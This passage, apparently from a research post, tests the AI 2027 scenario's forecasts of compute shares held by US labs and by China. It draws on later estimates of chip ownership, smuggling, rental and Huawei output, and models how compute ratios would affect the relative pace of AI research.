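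Much of the contracted capacity doesn't exist yet. InterCapital says the Amazon agreement covers up to 5 GW, as part of a ten-year spending commitment, and the agreement with Google and the chip designer Broadcom covers about 3.5 GW of TPUs between 2027 and 2031. The Google agreement has apparently grown. 22V Research (2026) understood from Broadcom's September earnings call that Anthropic would need 5 GW from Broadcom in 2027 and 10 GW in 2028. If the 5 GW arrives on time, Anthropic could pass Dean's 10 GW before the end of 2027, but that capacity doesn't count toward its 2026 share.

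The big cloud companies' budgets have the same problem. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) puts their capital spending for the year at nearly $700 billion, but some of that pays for leases and power contracts for future data centres.

Quarterly spending is a better guide to what Anthropic has now. A survey cited by Epoch AI found that one H100e cost between $1.30 and $1.60 an hour on a long-term contract in August 2025. Spending $10 billion a quarter at $1.50 an hour would rent about 3 million H100e, or 9% of the roughly 33 million running in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's spending is growing about fourfold a year, so it might finish the year with 5 million, or 12% of the total by then. This estimate is crude, since rental prices have risen in 2026 while the Google and Amazon chips that Anthropic uses are relatively cheap, but it suggests that Anthropic has nearly caught up with OpenAI.

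Some contracts add compute immediately because the chips are already running for another company. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, about 280,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2, for $1.25 billion a month. Epoch AI now lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as its user. Either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic could lose a noticeable part of its share within one quarter.

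Money doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to building the rest. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a case study of Anthropic's plans, concludes that financing is unlikely to be the first thing to hold back frontier developers.

### Who owns the chips

Dean's owner shares were less accurate than his user shares. The table compares his figures with ownership at the end of 2025. His figures for that date are the chips each company already had plus those he expected it to gain in 2025.

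| Company | Dean, end of 2024 | Implied by Dean, end of 2025 | Later estimates, end of 2025 | Dean, end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 21% | 22% | 25% | 18% |
| Microsoft | 13% | 19% | about 15% | 18% |
| Amazon | 16% | 20% | about 12% | 18% |
| Meta | 12% | 15% | about 11% | 9% |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | 2% | 8% | 3% | 9% |

The figure for Google comes directly from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which puts the company's total at about 5 million H100e, almost 4 million of them in TPUs. Meta had about 2.3 million.

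The figures for Microsoft and Amazon are rougher. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft accounted for 21% of Nvidia's data-centre sales and Amazon for about 9%. Nvidia had sold more than 13 million H100e, so Microsoft had at least 2.7 million and Amazon about 1.2 million. Microsoft also buys chips from AMD. Amazon also had 1.4 to 2 million of its own Trainium2 chips, which add roughly 0.9 to 1.3 million H100e.

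By Dean's figures, these five companies would have owned about 85% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, but they owned about two thirds. His forecast of their gains that year left too little for everyone else. Oracle, CoreWeave and dozens of smaller cloud companies became major owners. Epoch AI notes that projects supported by governments outside the United States also accounted for around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales.

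Ownership is still becoming more concentrated, as Dean expected. The combined share of Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

xAI is furthest behind. Its two Colossus sites had about 1.4 million H100e in mid-2026, and Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to grow to around 1.8 million by early 2027. That would be only about 4% of the world's stock, less than half of what Dean forecast for the end of the year. He also assumed that xAI would use every chip it owned, while SpaceX now rents some of them to Anthropic and Google.

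Google's share shows little sign of falling to 18%. If total sales grew at the usual rate, the 2 million H100e of TPUs that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 were more than a fifth of all the compute sold that quarter. But some TPUs will soon belong to other companies. Anthropic planned to start buying them outright in 2026, which would be a step towards the 6% of the world's stock that Dean expected the leading AI company to own.

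### Which company is leading?

In AI 2027, OpenBrain has both the best AI and the most compute. In reality, one company can have the best AI while another has the most compute, and a third may own the most chips.

The best model depends on the month and the task. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that Fable 5.1 was ahead on software engineering alone, by 167 to 164. By November, newer versions of the same two models led the index.

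OpenAI probably used the most compute at the end of 2025, but DeepMind may have used more, because the estimate for it is very uncertain. Google clearly owned the most. It had nearly three times as many H100e as OpenAI was using, but about half went to its cloud business, which rents chips to competitors such as Anthropic.

Dean's 9% for 2025 was slightly too low if OpenAI was the leader, but slightly too high if it was Anthropic, which had about 7%. For the end of 2026, the rough estimates are 12–17% for OpenAI and 12% for Anthropic, so his 14% is reasonable for either company.

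Which company counts as the leader matters more for how far ahead the leader is in compute. romeo defined the leading company as the one whose AI speeds up research the most, and METR's estimate of a doubled pace of progress makes Anthropic a serious candidate. Anthropic had only about two thirds of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025, whereas AI 2027's OpenBrain has more compute than any rival.

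## Does later data support China's share?

Later data supports the forecast for the compute that China uses, but not for the compute that its companies own. Chinese companies had bought just over 5% of the world's AI compute through official channels by the end of 2025, while Dean expected four of them alone to own 8–9%. Smuggled chips, smaller Chinese chipmakers and datacentres rented abroad bring the total that China uses to around 15%, close to Dean's 13–14%. The scenario's mid-2026 chip count was also roughly right, but the world's stock grew faster than China's. There is no sign of the merger that gives DeepCent most of the country's chips in the scenario.

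### What the 5% counts

According to Epoch AI, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold in recent years. Each of the top American cloud companies owned more, and the Chinese share has fallen over time.

Epoch AI gets this figure from chipmakers' sales. For Nvidia, it uses revenue from the A800, H800 and H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with US export rules, and adds the 10–20% of A100s that Chinese customers probably bought before the first controls in 2022. That comes to about 400,000 H100e. AMD disclosed $390 million of Chinese sales in 2025, which adds about 20,000. Epoch AI counts every Huawei chip as Chinese, since foreign buyers can usually get better American chips and risk penalties for using Huawei's. Huawei adds about 700,000 H100e, which brings China's total to 1.1 million of the 20 million sold worldwide, or 5.6%.

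The figure excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch AI estimates separately, and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which count towards whoever owns them. It also leaves out chips from Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and others, because Huawei is the only Chinese chip designer that Epoch AI tracks.

The 5% measures ownership of compute, so it can't be compared with the 12–14% that AI 2027 gives for China's use of compute. It should be compared with the 9% that Dean gave for ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together at the end of 2024. He expected that share to fall to 8% by the end of 2027, but a year into the forecast all Chinese companies together had less than 6%. Some smuggled chips may have reached the four companies, but Dean assumed that smuggling mainly supplied others.

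### What smuggling and rental add

China would need 2.4 million H100e to have 12% of the 20 million sold by the end of 2025. That is 1.3 million more than Epoch AI attributes to Chinese owners.

Published estimates add up to more than that. The most complete is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, in which the analyst Aqib Zakaria estimated how much compute Chinese companies get through every route. The table combines his figures for the smaller chipmakers and overseas rental with Epoch AI's for the rest.

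| Source of compute, end of 2025 | H100e (90% interval) | Share of the 20M sold |
|---|---|---|
| Official purchases from Nvidia and AMD | 0.4M | 2% |
| Huawei | 0.7M | 3.5% |
| Other Chinese chipmakers | 0.2M | 1% |
| Smuggled Nvidia chips | 0.66M (0.29M–1.6M) | 3% |
| **Total in China** | **2.0M** | **10%** |
| Rented abroad | 1.0M (0.6M–1.8M) | 5% |
| **Total that China uses** | **3.0M** | **15%** |

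If smuggling and rental were both at the bottom of their ranges, China would still use 2.2 million H100e, or 11%. So a 12% share doesn't require unusual amounts of either. Zakaria's own total is 2.8 million, or 14%, because he estimates less smuggling. His range of 1.8 to 4.8 million corresponds to 9% to 24%.

Rental is the least certain part. Zakaria listed the overseas clusters that Chinese companies are known to use, guessed a range for each, and multiplied the result to allow for undiscovered clusters. The biggest unknown is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for ByteDance. He asked all four major American cloud companies how much of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would tell him. US export rules generally allow these rentals, so the companies have no duty to report them.

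A separate post, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, puts the amount between 670,000 and about 9 million H100e. The upper figure is the most that American cloud companies could be renting to China, and isn't evidence that they rent close to that much. The lower figure is more useful because adding it to the chips in China already brings the country's share to 13%.

Nick Corvino, also writing for ChinaTalk, instead estimated how much compute China would need to train and run its AI models. He got 2.8 million H100e too, and the two analysts compared results only after finishing. Corvino admits that his method involves even more guesswork than Zakaria's, so the match is reassuring but may be partly luck.

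The 10% figure for China has better support. In October 2026, Epoch AI used customs records and Chinese production to estimate where the world's AI chips had gone. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarizes the result, putting about 10% of the compute since 2022 in China and 72% in the United States. This method doesn't require knowing who bought the chips or whether the sale was legal.

Zakaria argues that Chinese companies probably can't use rented overseas chips for large training runs because of the delay in sending data back and forth. That seems wrong, because the heavy traffic in a training run is between chips in the same datacentre. One of his readers made a similar point and suggested that China's restrictions on exporting user data are a bigger obstacle.

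Some sources give China about 11% for a different reason. *Europe 2031* uses Epoch AI's ownership data but measures chips by power consumption, which raises China's share from about 5% to 11.5%. Chinese chips need more electricity for the same work, so power consumption is a reasonable measure for planning power grids but a poor one for comparing AI research.

### The 15% from supercomputers

The older figure of 15% comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a 2025 paper by Epoch AI researchers and others. It is China's share of the performance in a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers, and the dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity.

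If the researchers found 15% of the world's capacity, the Chinese systems they found made up about 2% of the world total (15% of 15%). China's share of the whole is 15% only if they found the same proportion of China's capacity as of everyone else's. Its true share would be 7.5% if they found 30% of its capacity, and 22.5% if they found 10%.

The researchers believe the overall distribution is broadly representative, but they relied mainly on public sources such as company announcements and the Top500 list of supercomputers. They also left out any system with less than 1% of the performance of the leading one at the time. That could exclude a lot of China's compute, since smugglers often sell chips in batches of a few hundred.

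The Federal Reserve (2026) treats Epoch AI's data on Chinese clusters as a lower bound, because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. The data is certainly a lower bound on China's total compute, but not necessarily on its share, because the dataset also misses most of the compute outside China.

The 15% and the 5% are compatible, since they measure different things at different times. The 15% is from March 2025 and is based on where the compute is located, so the closest later figure is the 10% of compute that ended up in China.

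China's share probably did fall in between. Working back from the same estimates of sales and smuggling gives China very roughly 0.8 million of the 6.7 million H100e that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2024, or 12%. The world's total tripled during 2025, while China lost its main legal supply from Nvidia in April. Dean's starting point therefore looks about right, but he was wrong to expect the share to stay nearly constant.

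### The chip count for mid-2026

AI 2027 has China gaining 1.5 million H100e between mid-2025 and mid-2026, bringing its total to 3 million. The real gain was probably about 1.3 million.

| Source | AI 2027 (H100e) | Later evidence (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 800,000 | about 700,000 |
| Smuggled Nvidia chips | 450,000 | about 480,000, if smuggling continued at its 2025 pace |
| Legal imports | 250,000 | about 20,000 |
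| Other Chinese chipmakers | Not listed | perhaps 100,000 |
| **Total gain** | **1.5M** | **about 1.3M** |

Adding half a year of these gains to the 2 million H100e in China at the end of 2025 gives about 2.65 million in mid-2026, less than the story's 3 million. But chipmakers had sold about 33 million H100e worldwide by then, compared with the 27 million implied by Dean's forecast, so China's share was about 8%, not 11 or 12%. Epoch AI's customs-based figure is a little higher, at 10%, so 8–10% is a fair range for the share of the world's compute inside China in 2026.

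### Huawei's output

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, which agrees with a Wall Street Journal report of Huawei's expectations. The 2026 chips amount to 880,000 H100e, compared with about 23 million H100e for Nvidia that year. Huawei therefore produces less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia, and no more than 6% even if the estimates understate Huawei's output and overstate Nvidia's.

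The table's figure of 700,000 H100e is half of Huawei's output in each year, assuming output of roughly 500,000 in 2025. To reach that figure, Huawei needed a little over 1.1 million chips rather than the 2 million in AI 2027, with each chip equivalent to about 0.6 H100e.

Memory is the main constraint. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, had already identified high-bandwidth memory as the bottleneck in September 2025. Since then Huawei has designed its products around whatever memory it can get:

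| Chip | Estimated output in 2026 | Likely source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, more widely available memory, probably from the Chinese maker CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung memory, plus some that Huawei smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory from CXMT and XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

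Only about a sixth of these chips use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. The 950PR avoids the shortage, but it has half the memory bandwidth of the older 910C. Huawei recommends the 950PR for processing a model's input, which needs less bandwidth than generating the answer.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its foreign stockpile in 2026. With only Chinese memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. An Ascend chip also takes about eight months from the start of manufacturing to the finished package, compared with three months for similar chips at TSMC, according to a JP Morgan estimate cited by Tom's Hardware. Most of the Huawei chips that China could use in August 2027 are therefore already in production.

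This makes the scenario's later figures for China, such as 8.3 million H100e in August 2027, hard to reach. With Huawei's 880,000, smuggling at its 2025 pace and some smaller sources, China will have about 3.5 million at the end of 2026. It would then have to gain 4.8 million in eight months, more than five times what Huawei makes in all of 2026. China could get that much only through legal imports or smuggling on a far larger scale than before.

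### Nvidia's legal sales

AI 2027 forecast that China would import about a million chips like the H20 in the year to mid-2026. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, or 224,000 H100e, but almost all of them came before that year. The US government began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025, which stopped the sales. It lifted the restriction in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip.

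On 8 December 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 to China (McGuire, *China's AI Chip Deficit*). In January 2026, the US began to review licence applications case by case. According to Forkast, the policy covers chips with a Total Processing Performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 qualifies, with a Total Processing Performance of 15,800, the same as the H100. Exporters must also meet six conditions, including an independent laboratory review and a cap on shipments. *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026) adds that the chips had to pass through the United States so the government could collect a 25% tariff.

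Few H200 chips reached China for months. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported in July 2026 that more Chinese buyers had licences but deliveries were still negligible. American reluctance doesn't fully explain the delay. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said the official in charge of export controls had pressed his staff to approve sales faster. China was also deciding case by case which imports to allow.

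The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company's American licence reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips, but James (2026) found in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of them had to stay outside mainland China. The licensed chips therefore increase the compute Chinese companies use without adding much to the compute in China.

Then the sales stopped again. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips and related products to China in the quarter ending 25 October but was no longer shipping them. She didn't explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to the Reuters report in Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter includes no data-centre revenue from China (Betz,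 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*).

If Nvidia charged $25,000 to $30,000 for each H200, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 to 96,000 of them. Those chips would make up about 0.2% of the compute that chipmakers will have sold worldwide by the end of 2026. Legal sales have not changed China's share much so far, though they could have.

### Smuggling

Later data supports the scenario's figure for smuggling better than its figure for legal trade. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 159,000 H100e into China in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025. The scenario's figure of 450,000 for the year to mid-2026 is close to the 2025 estimate, although the 90% interval for that estimate runs from 189,000 to 1.3 million.

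Epoch AI made two estimates and combined them. The first starts from indictments and news investigations of chips that left the legal supply chain, adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases, and gives about 530,000 H100e for the two years together. The second multiplies the number of sellers on the black market inside China by how many chips each one handles, which gives about 700,000.

The result depends heavily on how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have found about a quarter of all smuggling, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allows for anything from 10% to 80%.

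Two cases account for almost 90% of the compute in the public allegations. In the larger case, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers to a front company that passed them on to China. The indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth of servers to China, but prosecutors seem to believe that at least half of the $2.5 billion worth got there. In the other case, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its datacentres than it had imported. It isn't certain that the missing chips went to China.

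With so few large cases, one discovery can change the estimates a lot. The Supermicro indictment alone raised Zakaria's estimate for 2025 from 240,000 H100e to 312,000.

Trade statistics provide some independent evidence of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the price of the Supermicro servers, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e, more than a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling. Some of these may be the same chips as in the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases.

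There is no comparable estimate for 2026. The prosecutions have disrupted several large operations, which should reduce smuggling. But the H200 was available legally for only a few months, so Chinese buyers still have a strong reason to look for other sources.

### Could outsiders be undercounting?

The main reason to think so is that hidden compute is hard to count. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, looked for diverted chips in six months of government records and concluded that its findings almost certainly understate the true volume. Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much compute China rents. If it rents 3 million H100e instead of 1 million, China would use about 25% of the world's compute.

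H100e also undervalues the H20, which runs finished models about 20% faster than an H100. For running models, China's 1.5 million H20s are equivalent to 1.8 million H100s instead of 224,000.

An official Chinese figure makes a very large undercount inside the country less likely. One of Zakaria's readers pointed to a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration that gave China's AI compute as 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it equals 1.6 million H100e, somewhat less than the 2 million in the table above. The government may not have counted smuggled chips, but without them the table's total is only 1.3 million.

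### Could they be overcounting?

Every estimate uses manufacturers' advertised performance, and Huawei's chips probably fall further short of it than Nvidia's do. Huawei's software is much less mature, so its chips spend more time idle. Epoch AI also described Huawei's supply in 2025 as prone to defects, which makes large training runs harder. If Huawei's chips did half as much useful work as their specifications suggest, the compute in China at the end of 2025 would be about 1.6 million H100e instead of 2 million.

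Some of the chips may not be in use. Epoch AI assumes Huawei sells everything it makes but acknowledges this may be wrong. Neither Epoch AI nor Zakaria subtracts chips that have burned out, and Nvidia won't repair smuggled ones in large clusters. Megaspeed's chips could also be counted twice, once as smuggled into China and once as rented in Malaysia.

Dean's own definition of AI-relevant compute also lowers the count. It excludes the H20 and most chips from smaller Chinese makers, which are less than a quarter as powerful as an H100. Without them, the compute in China falls to 1.6 million H100e, or about 8% of the world's, and the compute China uses falls to 2.6 million H100e, or 13% to 14%. By this definition, Dean's forecast of China's use was almost exactly right for the end of 2025.

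The undercount would have to be larger to change the conclusion. Correcting for overcounting could plausibly lower China's share by a few percentage points, while including hidden rentals could raise it by ten. But a national project could rely least on rented compute. For compute inside China, the possible overcount and undercount are closer in size.

### Has China pooled its compute?

In AI 2027, a collective led by DeepCent uses almost half of China's AI compute by mid-2026, but public evidence suggests Chinese companies still work independently. ByteDance and Tencent received H200s under separate allowances. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba have separate projects in Southeast Asia. About a third of the compute China uses is abroad, where a secure national project couldn't easily use it. Alibaba and Baidu design their own AI chips in competition with Huawei. Epoch AI's October 2026 study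 of how Chinese AI companies make money covers six leading firms, which compete for customers and together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic.

A government would struggle to hide a joint project that used half the country's chips, though it could hide a small one. The guarded datacentre complex in AI 2027 has 2 million H100e in February 2027, about as much as all of China had at the end of 2025. Huawei's real datacentre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, which puts it somewhere around 100,000 H100e.

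Without a merger, China's total is a poor guide to what its leading AI company can do. If the six firms shared all 3 million H100e equally, each would have had about 500,000 at the end of 2025, less than a third of what OpenAI was using. ByteDance probably has more than an equal share, but other Chinese companies, universities and government bodies also use some of the total.

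## How much would corrected shares change the speedups?

Corrected shares probably wouldn't change the speedups much, unless research depends on compute far more than Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed. With their compute exponent of 0.4, halving DeepCent's compute would slow its research by about a quarter. Whether that exponent is right and whether China pools its compute at all matter more.

The AI 2027 team also treated the shares as adjustable. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said the team did most of the compute forecast early and then used it in the scenario. He said they could change its numbers a bit afterwards without a very large effect on the rest, but changing the date or speed of takeoff would have required a lot of rewriting.

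### Pace and lag at different ratios

Suppose that two projects have equally good AIs and staff, and differ only in how much compute they have. The follower's pace relative to the leader's is then

(follower's compute ÷ leader's compute)ᵇ

where b is the compute exponent. The 0.4 comes from a poll answer that the authors adjusted, while b = 1 is the simplest reading of the story's sentence about DeepCent's compute deficit.

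The table also shows what would happen to a two-month lag, which is what DeepCent has in August 2027, after six more months.

| Leader's compute to follower's | Pace, b = 0.4 | Lag after six months, b = 0.4 | Pace, b = 1 | Lag after six months, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 76% | 3.5 months | 50% | 5 months |
| 4 to 1 | 57% | 4.6 months | 25% | 6.5 months |
| 10 to 1 | 40% | 5.6 months | 10% | 7.4 months |

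With half the leader's compute and b = 0.4, the follower makes 4.5 months of the leader's progress in six months, so its lag grows from 2 months to 3.5. With a quarter of the compute, it makes 3.4 months of progress and its lag more than doubles. With a tenth, its lag nearly triples.

If b = 1, a follower with half the compute makes three months' worth of progress in six months, and one with a quarter makes a month and a half's worth. A follower with a tenth of the compute makes only 0.6 months' worth, so its lag grows to 7.4 months, compared with 8 if it had stopped work altogether.

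The same arithmetic works when research is speeding up, as long as each project's pace depends only on its compute and how good its AIs are. The follower then goes through the same stages as the leader but takes longer over each one. If it lags by 3.5 months, its AIs are as good as the leader's were 3.5 months earlier. That could be a small difference in ability in 2025 and a very large one in late 2027.

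### Where the estimates fall

The first two rows below use the scenario's figures for August 2027, and the others use later estimates of real shares.

| Comparison | Ratio | Pace, b = 0.4 | Pace, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain 20%, DeepCent 10% | 2 to 1 | 76% | 50% |
| OpenBrain 20%, DeepCent 7.5% (its part of China's compute) | 2.7 to 1 | 68% | 38% |
| OpenAI 11%, all compute in China 10% (end of 2025) | 1.1 to 1 | 96% | 91% |
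| OpenAI 14%, all compute in China 9% (rough estimate for 2026) | 1.6 to 1 | 84% | 64% |
| OpenAI 11%, one of six Chinese firms 2.5% (end of 2025, if they shared equally) | 4.4 to 1 | 55% | 23% |

China as a whole is closer to OpenAI in compute than DeepCent is to OpenBrain, mainly because OpenAI doesn't yet have 20% of the world's compute. China used more compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025, including what Chinese companies rent abroad. But no Chinese project has close to the country's total.

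If China pooled three quarters of its compute, as in the scenario, the rough 2026 figures would give OpenAI a lead of 2.1 to 1. The scenario's ratio would then be about right, although both shares are lower than in the scenario.

There is no sound estimate for China's largest single developer. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) graded the scenario again in August but left out the prediction for DeepCent's compute budget because they had too little data. They thought 12% still seemed reasonable for China as a whole. The last row of the table is therefore only an illustration. It assumes that ByteDance has twice an equal share, which gives OpenAI a lead over it of 2.2 to 1.

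### DeepCent's multiplier of 10

If a project's multiplier depends only on how good its AIs are, an error in DeepCent's compute share can change its multiplier only by changing how far its AIs lag behind OpenBrain's. The dates in the story are enough to work out the size of that effect. Both projects have Agent-2 in February 2027, so any lag in August must have built up in the six months between. DeepCent's multiplier in August then equals OpenBrain's multiplier that many weeks or months earlier.

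The calculation below assumes that the ratio of compute stays constant, that DeepCent steals nothing more, and that OpenBrain's multiplier rises smoothly between the dates in the story.

| OpenBrain's compute to DeepCent's | Lag in August, b = 0.4 | DeepCent's multiplier, b = 0.4 | Lag in August, b = 1 | DeepCent's multiplier, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 to 1 | 1.0 month | 16 | 2.1 months | 10 |
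| 2 to 1 | 1.5 months | 13 | 3 months | 7 |
| 2.7 to 1 | 1.9 months | 10 | 3.8 months | 6 |
| 4 to 1 | 2.6 months | 8 | 4.5 months | 5 |
| 10 to 1 | 3.6 months | 6 | 5.4 months | 4 |

With 7.5% of the world's compute and the authors' exponent, DeepCent is almost exactly two months behind with a multiplier of 10, as in the story. This is probably a coincidence, since neither supplement contains such a calculation. A ratio of 1.6 to 1 with b = 1 gives nearly the same result, so we can't infer from the multiplier of 10 which exponent is right.

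Halving DeepCent's compute from 10% to 5% of the world's would lower its multiplier from 13 to 8 if b = 0.4. That is a real difference, but it is smaller than the uncertainty in OpenBrain's multiplier of 25. Another theft would erase the difference, because DeepCent would again have OpenBrain's latest AIs, however few chips it owned.

OpenBrain's multiplier is even less sensitive to its share. If the company had 17% of the world's compute instead of 20%, its research would go about 6% slower, and it would reach a multiplier of 25 less than two weeks later. With b = 1, the delay would be about a month.

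### Which errors matter most

Starting from the scenario's ratio of 2 to 1 and b = 0.4, each row changes one assumption.

| Change | DeepCent's relative pace |
|---|---|
| None | 76% |
| OpenBrain has 17% of the world's compute, not 20% | 81% |
| DeepCent's share is half as large | 57% |
| b = 1 | 50% |
| China doesn't merge its projects, so the ratio is 10 to 1 | 40% |

Raising the exponent b from 0.4 to 1 lowers the follower's relative pace more than halving China's share does, provided the leader has more than about 1.6 times the follower's compute. Near parity the exponent hardly matters, because a follower with nearly as much compute moves at nearly the same pace whatever b is. At the 1.1 to 1 ratio between OpenAI and the whole of China, raising b to 1 lowers China's relative pace only from 96% to 91%, while halving China's share lowers it to 73%.

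The accuracy of the shares also matters much more if AI 2027's exponent is wrong and b is actually 1. Halving China's share would then take DeepCent from 50% to 25% of OpenBrain's pace.

The post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* quotes the view that there is no good estimate of b, which measures how strongly AI research needs both compute and ideas. The same passage compares AI research to American manufacturing, where labour is a fairly poor substitute for capital. If AI research were similar, extra labour could make software progress at most about six times as fast with the same compute.

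Near that ceiling, only more compute would help, so b would be close to 1. But then OpenBrain couldn't reach a multiplier of 25 either, unless better research taste raised the ceiling. Raising b to 1 because compute is a severe bottleneck is therefore inconsistent with leaving OpenBrain's multiplier at 25.

The age of the AIs affects the speedups more than any plausible correction to the shares would. OpenBrain's multiplier rises from 10 to 25 between June and August, or about 1.6-fold a month. Falling one more month behind therefore slows DeepCent's research about as much as losing two thirds of its chips would if b = 0.4.

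### How the authors' later model treats compute

The AI 2027 models couldn't have been used to answer these questions, because the timelines model treated labour as the only input to algorithmic progress and the takeoff simulation held compute constant. In the AI Futures Model, released in December 2025, the AI Futures Project made research speed depend on compute for experiments as well. This change made the forecast date for a superhuman coder about a year later. Slower projected growth in the leading company's compute and staff added about another year.

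In the new model, experiment compute (C) and coding labour (L), both human and AI, determine how many experiments a company gets through:

experiments = [α(C^0.65)^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here α sets the relative weight of compute and labour. The default ρ is about −0.16, and a negative ρ means neither input can fully replace the other. The model multiplies the result by research taste to get "research effort". This effort improves the company's algorithms, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. Better algorithms and more training compute then produce more capable AIs, which do more of the coding and choose better experiments.

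At present levels of labour, ten times as much experiment compute gives about 2.5 times as much research effort, which is again an exponent of 0.4 (10^0.4 ≈ 2.5). As AIs supply more coding labour, the second term in the formula shrinks towards zero and the number of experiments becomes proportional to C^0.65, so the exponent rises towards 0.65. At that exponent, a project with half the compute has 64% of the pace, and one with a tenth has 22%. In this model, compute does matter more once labour is abundant, as suspected, but the exponent for research effort stays well below 1.

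The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) mostly changed how the model extrapolates coding ability. The August update made a bigger change to how the model treats compute. Lifland and colleagues now simulate the leading AI's training run, because a better algorithm is no use until the company has trained an AI with it. A company short of compute therefore runs fewer experiments and also takes longer to train an AI that uses the results.

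Treating training this way can make a large difference. In simulations that do so, cutting a company's compute for experiments, AI researchers and training to a tenth slows its AI progress about sixfold (80% interval: 3.5 to 8 times). A single exponent of about 0.8 on compute would give the same slowdown. If that exponent also held for smaller cuts, a follower with half the leader's compute would move at 58% of the leader's pace. After six months, a two-month lag would have grown to 4.5 months.

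The 0.8 and the 0.4 don't contradict each other, because the 0.8 covers AI progress as a whole and the 0.4 covers only algorithms. The 0.8 is the better guide to a race, which depends on how good each side's AIs are and not just on its algorithms. The b = 0.4 columns therefore probably understate how quickly DeepCent would fall behind.

The model simulates only the leading AI company, however, not a follower. The November 2026 update by Lifland and colleagues also starts from an estimate of progress at a single company, Anthropic. Running the model with less compute roughly approximates a follower that has to discover everything for itself. But DeepCent begins with a stolen AI model and has a spy inside OpenBrain, and even a follower that doesn't steal can read published papers.

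### What the formula leaves out

**Absolute amounts.** The formula uses only the ratio of compute, so it gives the same answer for 14 million H100e against 7 million as for 14 against 7. But some steps may need a training run of a minimum size. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 30% chance that, unless algorithms improved first, training the skills that separate a superhuman AI researcher from a superhuman coder would take more compute than training the coder did. A follower might then have to wait for chips even if its research was going well.

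Growth in compute limits how long that wait could be. Dean forecasts that the leading company's compute will grow 3.4-fold a year. At that rate, the company would have had half as much compute about seven months earlier and a tenth as much almost two years earlier.

A follower might also stop falling behind. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), experiment compute drives algorithmic progress, and AI capabilities grow in proportion to the growth of compute, so halving that growth halves the growth of the time horizon (the length of the tasks that AIs can complete). This relationship concerns how fast compute grows rather than how much a project has, so it is not the same as b = 1. If two projects' compute grew equally fast, both would eventually improve at the same rate, with the smaller one a fixed distance behind.

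**Chip quality and networking.** If Chinese-made chips do only half the useful work they are rated for, the ratio of OpenAI's compute to the compute in China at the end of 2025 rises from 1.1 to about 1.4, and China's relative pace falls from 96% to 88% with b = 0.4. Poor connections between chips or between sites would hurt large training runs more than small experiments, so no single correction covers both.

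**The portion of compute used for research** could easily affect the speedups more than an error in the shares. Dean expected the leading company to end up using 35% of its compute for experiments, but a follower can choose a different portion. If OpenBrain used half of its compute to serve customers, as OpenAI did in 2025, while a state-backed DeepCent served hardly anyone, a 2 to 1 lead in total compute would leave the two projects with equal amounts for research and training.

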